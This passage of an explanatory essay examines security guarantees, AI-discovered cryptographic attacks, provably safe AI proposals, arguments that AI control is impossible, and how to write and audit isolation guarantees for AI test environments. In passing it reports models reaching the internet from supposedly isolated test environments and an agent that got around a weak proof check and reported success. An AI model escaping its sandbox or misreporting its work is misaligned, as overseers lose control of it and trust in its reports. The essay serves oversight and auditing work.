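Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) summarizes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is right in that users would need keys twice as large for the same security, but the exponents above fell by only 28% to 41%. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert in lattices and mostly advised on managing the project. One of the model's agents had rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

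The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that he finds it concerning that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He adds that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key encryption for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that another researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different route. If so, the result did not depend on one lucky run.

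How much a clean record shows depends on who was looking. Suppose there is an even chance that a scheme has a serious flaw, and that reviewers would find an existing flaw 20% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

If a new method would find 90% of such flaws, whoever tries it first has about a 40% chance of breaking a scheme that has just passed review. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever attackers improve faster than the record grows. It casts doubt on the assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard, but it does not invalidate the security proofs. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that the usual definitions of security already cover every efficient attacker, including an AI system.

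By the same calculation, a failed attack by a strong searcher is stronger evidence that there is no flaw. If reviewers who would find 90% of flaws find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50% to about 9%. Anthropic also had its model attack AES, the most widely used block cipher. At first the model did not try, on the grounds that AES was the most-studied block cipher in existence and there was nothing easy to find. After more prompting, it sped up an attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impractical.

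In late November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, also found by its models, for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. It becomes faster than any earlier method as keys get larger. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that 21 independent cryptographers saw no practical threat, because at the key sizes in use the attack needs far more computation than older ones. Anthropic became less confident in lattices with the kind of structure these standards use, and more confident in those without it. It found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

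### When somebody looks for the false assumption

Koblitz and Menezes describe cryptography as an unusual branch of applied mathematics because it deals with malicious opponents rather than natural phenomena. For example, the curve Bluetooth uses has no point with y equal to zero, so an honest device never sends one. Billions of devices could have paired for decades without revealing the flaw, but an attacker who knows about it succeeds one time in four.

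The devices could have checked that the point they received was on the curve. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) reports a similar omission. HAWK's specification claimed additional security properties, but the software that verifies signatures hardly checks the public key, which an attacker may have chosen.

To prevent accidents, engineers need to know how often an assumption fails in ordinary use, but to stop adversaries, they need to know how much effort it takes to make the assumption fail. The clinic at Tyler used its Therac-25 for two years before the data-entry error harmed anyone, but someone who wanted to cause an overdose could have done so on the first day. An adversary has to find an attack only once but must carry it out against each target. Finding the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, and using it would take 2¹⁰⁸ operations for each HAWK-512 key. The cost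 of finding an attack can fall quickly as AI systems improve, and publishing the attack reduces that cost to almost nothing for everyone else.

The AI tests belong partly to each group. OpenAI's models were not trying to harm anyone, but they used a substantial amount of computing to find a way to the internet, so it was no protection that the package service's flaws rarely came up in normal use.

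### How often do such claims fail?

Engineers and journalists write about these cases because the systems failed, so the cases can't give a failure rate or show that the patterns cause failures. Many factories, for example, have brought in updates on USB drives without harm, and nobody counts them. The discovery times are also biased, because the AI tests took place in 2026 and any breach that takes ten years to notice is still missing from the table.

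Lists of faulty proofs have the same weakness. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that contained errors, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. Going by the publication dates, the median time before someone explained the error was about seven and a half years. Koblitz and Menezes blame deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read, but they do not say how many proofs of similar importance were correct. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, makes the same objection to another survey of failed "provably secure" schemes, and adds that the survey gives no figures for schemes without proofs.

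Bernstein instead started from a fixed group, all 69 schemes that NIST accepted into an earlier competition in 2017. He counted a scheme as broken if a published attack made its smallest version easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Not broken during the first round of review | 48 | 12 (25%) |
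| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

A quarter of the schemes that survived the first round were broken in the following five years, all before AI systems could find such attacks. One of them, SIKE, reached the fourth round a few weeks before human researchers published an attack that recovered a key in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Given this rate of failure, HAWK's survival for two years was not strong evidence that it was secure.

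The schemes NIST chose did worse than the rest, perhaps because NIST favoured speed or because being chosen attracted attackers. Chance is hard to rule out, since four of the ten broken schemes had related designs and were broken by the same attack. Some schemes counted as unbroken may also have undiscovered flaws.

These figures are for new designs. No comparable count seems to exist for published security proofs or safety arguments, although the retraction rates that Ord and colleagues used are a rough substitute. AI systems may make such a count practical. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a model found a fatal gap in a cryptographic proof by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who acknowledged it after two outside experts had confirmed it. Running such a model on every proof from one year's conferences would give the number of errors and the number of proofs.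 Experts would still have to check the results, because the model's output also included less relevant objections.

### Claims that have held

Some claims of impossibility have survived every attempt to refute them. The best known is for the one-time pad, which encrypts a message m of n bits by combining it with a random key k of the same length, so that c = m ⊕ k. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that an eavesdropper who sees c learns nothing about the message except its length. For any message m and any c, exactly one key turns one into the other, namely k = m ⊕ c, and every key has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Every message is therefore equally likely to produce the c that the eavesdropper sees, and

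P(m | c) = P(m) × 2⁻ⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ = P(m).

Shannon's theorem assumes that the key is truly random, stays secret and encrypts only one message, so neither the breaking of Soviet messages nor the attack on WPA2 contradicts it. American codebreakers were able to read some of the Soviet messages because officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s. The attack on WPA2 also depended on reuse, although WPA2 never had the one-time pad's guarantee because it computes its key stream from a short key.

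Other claims have held up under serious testing, including those for the verified parts of the CompCert compiler and for the verified protocols that Fonseca's team examined. Each claim that held covers a narrow property. The one-time pad hides a message's content but does not stop an attacker from altering it, and CompCert's proof does not show that the program being compiled is correct. These claims also rest on few assumptions, and little besides the proof has to be right. Having few assumptions is not enough, though, because an air gap seems to need only one, that nothing crosses it, and air gaps have still failed. It also matters who controls whether the assumptions hold. The people who use a one-time pad can decide never to reuse a key, and Shannon's theorem holds regardless of an attacker's intelligence or computing power. HAWK's designers had no control over whether somebody would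 find a symmetry, so a cleverer attacker could make their assumption false without touching their system.

This explanation comes from a few successes that are well known because they succeeded, so it has the same selection bias as the list of failures. The tests of CompCert and the distributed systems are better evidence because the testers examined verified and unverified code together.

Narrow claims can also be impractical to rely on. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte with a one-time pad must first share a gigabyte of random key by some other safe route. Almost everyone therefore uses ciphers such as AES, and the main evidence that AES is secure is that 25 years of attacks have failed.

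## Proposals to make AI provably safe

Some researchers want guarantees about AI that, like Shannon's theorem, would hold however intelligent the adversary is. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious case, arguing that mathematical proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics".

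### An untrusted AI and a small checker

The proposal builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. A program comes with a machine-readable proof that it satisfies a stated specification. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so the computer's owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the program.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's version, people write the specification, and a powerful AI writes the program and the proof that it meets the specification. Finding a proof may take enormous ability, but checking one is mechanical, because each step has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Tegmark notes that a checker for one proof language takes 350 lines of Python, few enough for a person to read. If the checker is sound, even a superintelligent AI cannot make it accept a false theorem.

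Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this to physical machines. Secure hardware would check a proof of safety before letting a device act, so a drone without one would not take off, and a data centre's chips would not run an uncertified AI program. Governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in these checks.

Tegmark and his colleagues do not expect to prove much about neural networks, which they consider too messy. In their proposal, a network would learn how to do a task, and other software would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark's example is a small network that learned to add binary numbers. His team's software turned the network's method into Python, and the team proved that the resulting program adds any two numbers correctly. But most of what people want from AI is harder to specify than addition.

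The checker means users don't have to trust the AI's honesty, but they still have to trust the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but an attacker with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the right code would still have opened for anyone who guessed it.

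Spectre and the heated memory chips showed that hardware stays on the list too. A proof is about a model of the chip, not the real chip that the laws of physics govern, so Tegmark's phrase overstates what a proof can establish.

Checking an AI's proof can itself be a security risk. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that files for Lean, a popular proof tool, can contain code that runs while Lean is translating the file into a proof. Someone who checks a file from an untrusted AI may therefore run the AI's code before the small trusted part of Lean has examined anything. Translating the file on an isolated machine and passing only the finished proof to a separate checker would avoid this risk.

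### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader and less absolute approach. A "guaranteed safe" system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then shows how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model. It can prove that the AI always meets the specification, give an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or produce an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

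Some proponents of provably safe AI argue that testing alone cannot guarantee safety. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This improvement is good evidence for the value of theory, but civil engineers achieved it with calculations and safety margins, which are closer to a probability estimate than to a proof.

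A temperature controller shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI runs the heater in a chemical tank whose contents must never exceed 80 °C. Once a minute, it decides whether the heater should be on. Nobody knows exactly how fast the tank warms up, because this depends on how full it is. But the engineers are confident that the temperature rises by at most 3 °C in a minute with the heater on, and does not rise with it off. Their thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C. If T is the temperature now and T′ the temperature at any point in the next minute, their world model is

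T′ ≤ T + 3 with the heater on, and T′ ≤ T with the heater off.

This is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it allows everything that can really happen and probably some things that cannot. It gives bounds on the temperature, not a prediction. The engineers add a *gatekeeper*, a simple device that keeps the heater off whenever the thermometer reads above 75 °C. If the heater is on, the true temperature was at most 76 °C when the minute began, so it stays at or below 79 °C. If the heater is off, the temperature does not rise. A tank that starts at or below 79 °C therefore stays there, whatever the AI decides.

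A more precise model could be less safe. If the engineers had assumed a perfect thermometer and a rise of exactly 2 °C a minute, they could have proved that a cut-off of 78 °C was enough. But if the temperature then rose by 3 °C in a minute, the tank would reach 81 °C. A model can also be too cautious. If it allowed for a rise of 70 °C a minute, the gatekeeper would have to keep the heater off above 9 °C, which would keep the tank safe but make it useless.

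The heater's switch might also stick in the "on" position, and then the tank would overheat despite a valid proof. The engineers could add this to the model as a probability. If the chance of the switch sticking is at most one in a million per day, the chance of overheating in a year is at most 365 in a million, or about 0.04%. But if there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something else, such as a chemical reaction that gives off heat, the real risk may be much higher, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave.

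### Can anyone model the world this way?

A tank is easy to describe, but critics doubt that the method extends to the dangers that motivate it. Andrew Dickson argues in a long critique of both papers that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that no physical machine comes with a guarantee as strong as a proof. Engineers formally verified some of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they could not prove that the rover would land. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

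He also considers the proposal for DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make anything dangerous. He argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, and that in 2022 a leading team simulated just 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro answers that he never proposed this, and that the machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, replies that a model can be conservative without being exact. It could reject every sequence that might help a virus enter a human cell, although this would also block some useful therapies.

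These replies make the proof much more feasible, mainly by changing what it proves. Omohundro's machine would provably make only what is on the list, and the list's safety would depend on the board's judgement. That may be a very good arrangement, but its guarantee is narrower than "this machine cannot make anything harmful".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that he likes formal verification but that many papers "substantially over-claim". He thinks safety depends on the whole social and technical setting. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, he challenged readers to write a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would not also block valuable research. He also complains that advocates use well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees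 are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary.

Human psychology is the hardest case for these proposals. When Ammann published her reply to the critics, a commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone could model people cautiously enough to prove that an AI would not manipulate them. Ammann had already conceded much of this in the reply. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. To limit a powerful AI's influence on its users, she would require it to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining. This would work only for questions with a single right answer, and most requests for advice or an essay don't have one.

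Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds also disagree about monitoring. Ammann wants guaranteed systems to watch for anything the model doesn't allow, and to switch to a simple backup controller if it happens. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He is right about an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one needs monitoring to check that the condition still holds. If the tank warmed by 5 °C in a minute, a monitor could detect that the model was wrong, perhaps in time to act. The monitor would not help if the backup controller relied on the same stuck switch.

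Omohundro's main reply is that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find its flaws. AI systems have already found flaws in sandboxes, browsers and HAWK, which supports his second point. This is a reason to want a guarantee, but it does not show that one is available. In the *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* discussion, he acknowledges that an adversary could defeat an engineer's model of a steel beam by tampering with how the steel is made, and concludes that formal models must cover such tampering too. But a model of the steelworks would have its own assumptions, so it is hard to see where the modeling would stop.

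The same discussion covers a difficulty with proving anything about large neural networks directly. One method tracks the range of possible values through each step of a calculation, but the ranges can become too wide. Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but treating the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0). Another participant argued that in a large model these ranges would grow until they ruled nothing out. Omohundro replied that better provers can keep track of how values are related, but he accepted that bounding the networks behind chatbots may not be fruitful. He would rather have the network write a simpler program and prove that program safe.

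### A bet on an unpickable lock

One project under discussion was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce one, and Ben Goldhaber, another of the 17 authors, accepted. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000, so Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even.

Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced both a formally verified lock design whose proof covers picking and at least three working copies. He also wins if somebody picks the lock. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock may study it beforehand.

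In a later comment on *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber put his chances of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. He was unsure how much AI might speed up the work, so he did not concede. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement, and the first deadline is at the end of this month.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, that would provide little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It would show that a fairly small physical project attracted too little effort to be finished in two years. The participants also had trouble defining "picking", such as whether it should include a robot arm taking the master key from its owner's pocket. One of them thought a good definition would be a large part of the work.

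### AI-written code with proofs

AI systems have become much better at writing ordinary software and proving it correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both the code and the proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The mix of tasks differed by language, so the figures compare the languages only roughly.

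On an easier set of Dafny tasks, where the program already existed and the model had to supply missing parts of the proof, success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one model solved. The best single model reached about 89%, which is still a large improvement. Tegmark (2025), in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, cited the rise to 96% as evidence of rapid progress.

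Newer systems can handle larger tasks. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, let a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach. The agent proved every intermediate theorem they gave it, including all 318 in a project where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on writing both the code and the proofs for whole multi-module software projects, and found that current agents still fall short at this scale. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

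As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining errors is in the specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which added formal specifications and proofs to 500 real programming tasks, calls writing the specification "the key unmet challenge". Bursuc and colleagues found that a handful of their own specifications had trivial solutions, in some cases because a model had dropped a condition when translating the specification from another language.

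*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder passed its proof but worked correctly for only one of its intended parameter sets. In another case, the prover accepted software that derived a key with its parts in the wrong order. In a third, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Vero* lets agents prove that no program could meet a given specification, which exposed mistakes while its developers were preparing the tasks. This method cannot catch a specification that a program can meet but that describes the wrong behavior.

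These proofs are all about software that an AI wrote, not about the AI itself. A model that writes a flawless encryption library may still break out of its test environment. Tegmark's answer is to deploy only the verified programs that people extract from the most powerful networks, and never the networks themselves. Companies now deploy the networks directly. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified programs. If he is wrong, developers who followed his plan would have to give up much of what makes the networks useful.

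### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and work began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

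ARIA has since changed most of this. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialized machine learning and moved the money to its tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects only the people who use it, so it offers less protection once anyone can run a similar model without one.

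Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where formal methods have a stronger record. In an earlier American programme, for example, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. She also expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mostly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme is developing ways for people to review them.

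Published results are still modest. ARIA highlights a project on medicine supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports no deployed system with a quantitative guarantee. Its *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build verified security software, which other specialists will attack. ARIA has not yet announced the teams from the first round. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure. However, its aim has moved from making powerful AI safe to act towards using AI to make other software secure.

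### The claim that control is impossible

Other researchers argue that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI. This is an impossibility claim too, and the same questions apply to it.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any harmless program T, one can write a second program that runs T and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if T finishes, so a procedure that always detected harm correctly would also determine whether T finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none has.

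The mathematics is correct, but Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that classifies every program correctly. The conclusion that control is impossible also assumes that control requires such a checker. A gatekeeper only has to be sound, meaning that every program it accepts is safe. It can reject anything that comes without a proof, including many harmless programs. Java's verifier works this way, rejecting some harmless programs because it cannot confirm that they obey the type rules.

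Engineers can also write a program with its proof in mind. Rice's theorem, by then more than half a century old, did not stop the seL4 developers from completing their first proof in 2009, because they needed to prove something about only one kernel, not every possible program. The tank's gatekeeper did not have to analyse the AI at all.

The argument still shows that no company can build a test that takes any finished AI system and always determines correctly whether it is safe. Every sound checker will reject some safe systems, and the most useful ones may be among them. A checker would also need a formal definition of harm, which Rice's theorem does not supply.

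The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his examples is the order "Disobey!", which an AI can neither follow nor refuse without contradiction. This shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but a system might still keep a tank below 80 °C. His point about the burden of proof is stronger. Nobody has shown that a superintelligent AI can be controlled, and he thinks the people who want to build one should have to show this first.

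## How to state and audit a guarantee about an AI system

Yampolskiy wants developers to show that they can control an AI before they build it. To do that, they would first have to write down what they are promising. AI control proposals would provide a weaker guarantee than Tegmark's proofs, namely that certain measures, such as limits on a model's access, would prevent serious harm whatever the model's aims.

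A control claim covers models only up to some level of ability. Measures that stop a model that can write ordinary malware may not stop one that can find new flaws in those measures. The claim is therefore a conditional guarantee like the others. Its threat model has the AI model as the attacker and includes an estimate of that model's ability.

### Rewriting "the model has no internet access"

Anthropic's test prompts stated that the model had no internet access, which was false. The prompts also left out which environment the claim covered, whether it included indirect routes, and who had checked it. A well-formed guarantee covers such details in eight parts: the property, the version of the system, the AI's assumed ability, the assumptions, the evidence, the remaining probability of failure, the events that would void the guarantee, and a review date. An imaginary company could fill them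 in as follows.

A guarantee should state a property that somebody could test. "No internet access" might mean only that there is no direct connection, which was true of OpenAI's environment. A better wording is that, during a test, no program in the environment can exchange data with any computer outside a listed set of test machines. This covers indirect routes, such as a model getting data out through a package service. It does not cover results that staff copy out afterwards, which need a separate guarantee.

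The company then identifies the exact version the guarantee covers, so that nobody can apply it to a different system. Engineers can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a set of files that changes if anyone alters them. The guarantee would give the hash of the environment's settings and name the supplier's exercises and the model under test. If Wasmtime's developers had tied their proof to a hash of the compiler's code, their later change would have altered the hash and shown at once that the proof no longer applied.

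The company assumes that the model fully controls its own machine, can find unknown flaws in any software it can reach, and works for up to 48 hours. It also assumes that the model cannot persuade an employee to plug in a cable, so the guarantee would not cover a model that did.

Each assumption about the environment needs an owner, who has to answer for it, and a test that could show it to be false.

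| Assumption | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The network equipment forwards traffic only to listed machines | Head of networks | Before each batch of tests, try to reach outside addresses from every machine |
| The supplier's machines have no outside connection of their own | The company's test lead, with a named engineer at the supplier | Make the same attempts from the supplier's machines |
| No permitted service passes data to or from the outside | The company's test lead | List every service, then have skilled people and a capable model attack each one for a fixed time |
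| The virtual machine software confines the model's code | Head of infrastructure | Check the version against published flaws and hire outsiders to attack it |

Anthropic's environment would have failed the second test. OpenAI's would have passed the first and might have failed the third, depending on the attackers' skill. Ownership matters because when two organizations share an assumption, each can easily think the other has checked it. After its misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible rule for any assumption that involves a supplier.

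The evidence is the record of these tests, with the date, the version, the people who ran them and every failure they found.

The remaining probability is harder to estimate. Suppose the company has set up the environment from scratch 300 times, tested it each time and never found an open connection. By the 3/n rule, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its set-ups have a connection that the test would detect. It has to count set-ups rather than runs, because 1,000 runs in one badly configured environment all share the same open connection and so count as one trial.

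No such count can give the chance that a model will find an unknown flaw in a permitted service, because that depends on the model's skill. The company should write "not estimated" and describe what would limit the harm if the model found one, such as monitoring that ends a test within five minutes of an outside connection. It can check the monitoring too, by making a harmless outside connection from a decoy machine without telling the people on duty.

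The guarantee should become void and the tests should stop if the network settings change, a new supplier or service is added, a model exceeds the assumed ability, or even one unexplained connection to the outside appears. Under such a rule, the OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet in May might have stopped the tests that day. The company should also set a review date, say in three months, because attackers' methods improve even if the environment stays the same.

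Few people will read all eight parts, so the company also needs a short version that keeps the main condition. It could write, "We found no route to the internet when we tested this environment on 1 December, but a very capable model might find one."

### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs that are an example of careful scope. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Each library in the project comes with small test programs that pass these inputs to some of its functions. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude prove that such programs cannot crash on *any* input up to a set size.

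EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a computer running Linux on a RISC-V processor. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The test programs are single-threaded, which means they do one thing at a time.

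Even within these limits, testing could not achieve this result, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size and fuzzing can try only a minute fraction of them. The proofs also apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The same details show who cannot rely on the guarantee. Someone who runs one of the libraries on an Intel or ARM processor runs different machine code from the code the proof covers. A program may call functions that the test programs never reach, or call the library from several threads at once. A library can also give wrong answers without crashing. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, so the proof covers the repaired code, and a user with an older copy may still have those bugs.

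Anthropic's summary of the work said that Claude had "formally proved security properties" in 123 libraries. A person who read only that could miss the conditions on the proofs. EconoTimes listed the processor, the input size and the restriction to certain entry points directly under its headline. Reporters can evidently include the conditions of a proof when the people who did the work state them clearly.

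### Auditing the claim

People who write a guarantee usually want it to be true, so someone else should look for where it fails. An auditor can begin with the verification boundary. Kobeissi sorted the failures of this boundary in libcrux into five types, then found the same types in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how well they managed the failures through systematic documentation, automatic runs of the proofs and clear statements of scope. Kobeissi is not a neutral judge of which project did better, but the same types of failure in both suggest that auditors should expect them even in careful work.

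In minutes, an auditor can compare a project's list of verified modules with its build settings to see whether the checker ran on everything listed. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) makes this comparison for libcrux.

The Ethereum Foundation has published an audit of this kind, examining a claim of formal verification for SP1, software that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly. The auditors listed the assumptions stated in the developers' announcement, including unusual ones such as the correctness of certain lookup tables. They then worked up from the foundations of the proofs as they stood on the day of the announcement, recording every axiom and everything the developers had proved from those axioms. Readers can therefore compare what the developers announced with what they assumed.

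A neural network has no file of axioms to check, so an auditor of an AI test environment would list every machine, service and person between the model and the outside world, and ask which of them the isolation depends on.

The next step is to test the property itself, because a configuration file records what somebody intended, which may differ from what the system does. Xen's configuration could show the floppy drive as disabled while part of it still worked. To check that a model cannot reach the internet, the auditor has to try to connect from the model's machine. The auditor also has to stage a breach to check that staff would notice one.

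An auditor should rerun proofs on the version of the software in use. Bhargavan calls formal proofs "living artifacts", and his company's rules require every addition to its software to come with a statement of its verification status. The libcrux case suggests that such rules are not enough. The auditor should run the checker on a clean computer, with every module switched on, and confirm that the resulting program is the one users have. If a claim is based on tests of an AI model, the auditor should likewise repeat the tests on the deployed model with its actual instructions, tools and safeguards, since changing any of these can change how the model behaves.

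Past records can show that a guarantee has already failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's second, wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check of the method but not a strong one. A search that detects a fraction r of incidents will find all four with probability r⁴, which is still 5% when r is 47%. An auditor could learn more by planting invented incidents in the records. If the search found all 60 of 60 planted incidents, the same calculation would put r above 95%, at least for incidents like these.

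Outside reviewers can find what insiders overlook, but their access limits how much their opinion is worth, so they should publish the terms they worked under. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risk that companies' own AI agents might act against them. It gives a four-week assessment window and names the four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

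### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

A guarantee about isolation is rarely enough to decide whether a whole activity is safe. Safety engineers combine such guarantees in a safety case, which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported with evidence. For the imaginary company, the broad claim might be that its hacking tests will not harm outsiders. That could rest on two narrower claims: that the environment is isolated, and that monitoring would stop a test in time if the isolation failed. The company would then explain why these two claims are enough and support them with test results and reviews.

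A good case also records doubts, which specialists call *defeaters*. For example, someone might object that the monitoring does not cover the supplier's machines. Those making the case then have to show why the gap does not matter, close it, or leave the doubt in the document for the decision-maker to see.

Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot air pipe. BAE Systems had missed this danger in the safety case it completed for the aircraft in the preceding years.

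Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors. He traced them to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which had turned the work into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. He also criticized the Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, for accepting the work.

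The safety case format did not prevent any of this. Authors who already believe a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a long document can make their belief look like a finding. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the dangers. His findings also show that a column for open doubts is useful only if somebody with the power to refuse approval reads it.

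### Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies have recently begun to write such documents. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished several arguments a developer can make, including that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, and that the model can be trusted. The first argument is usually the easiest to support, but it holds only until the model improves.

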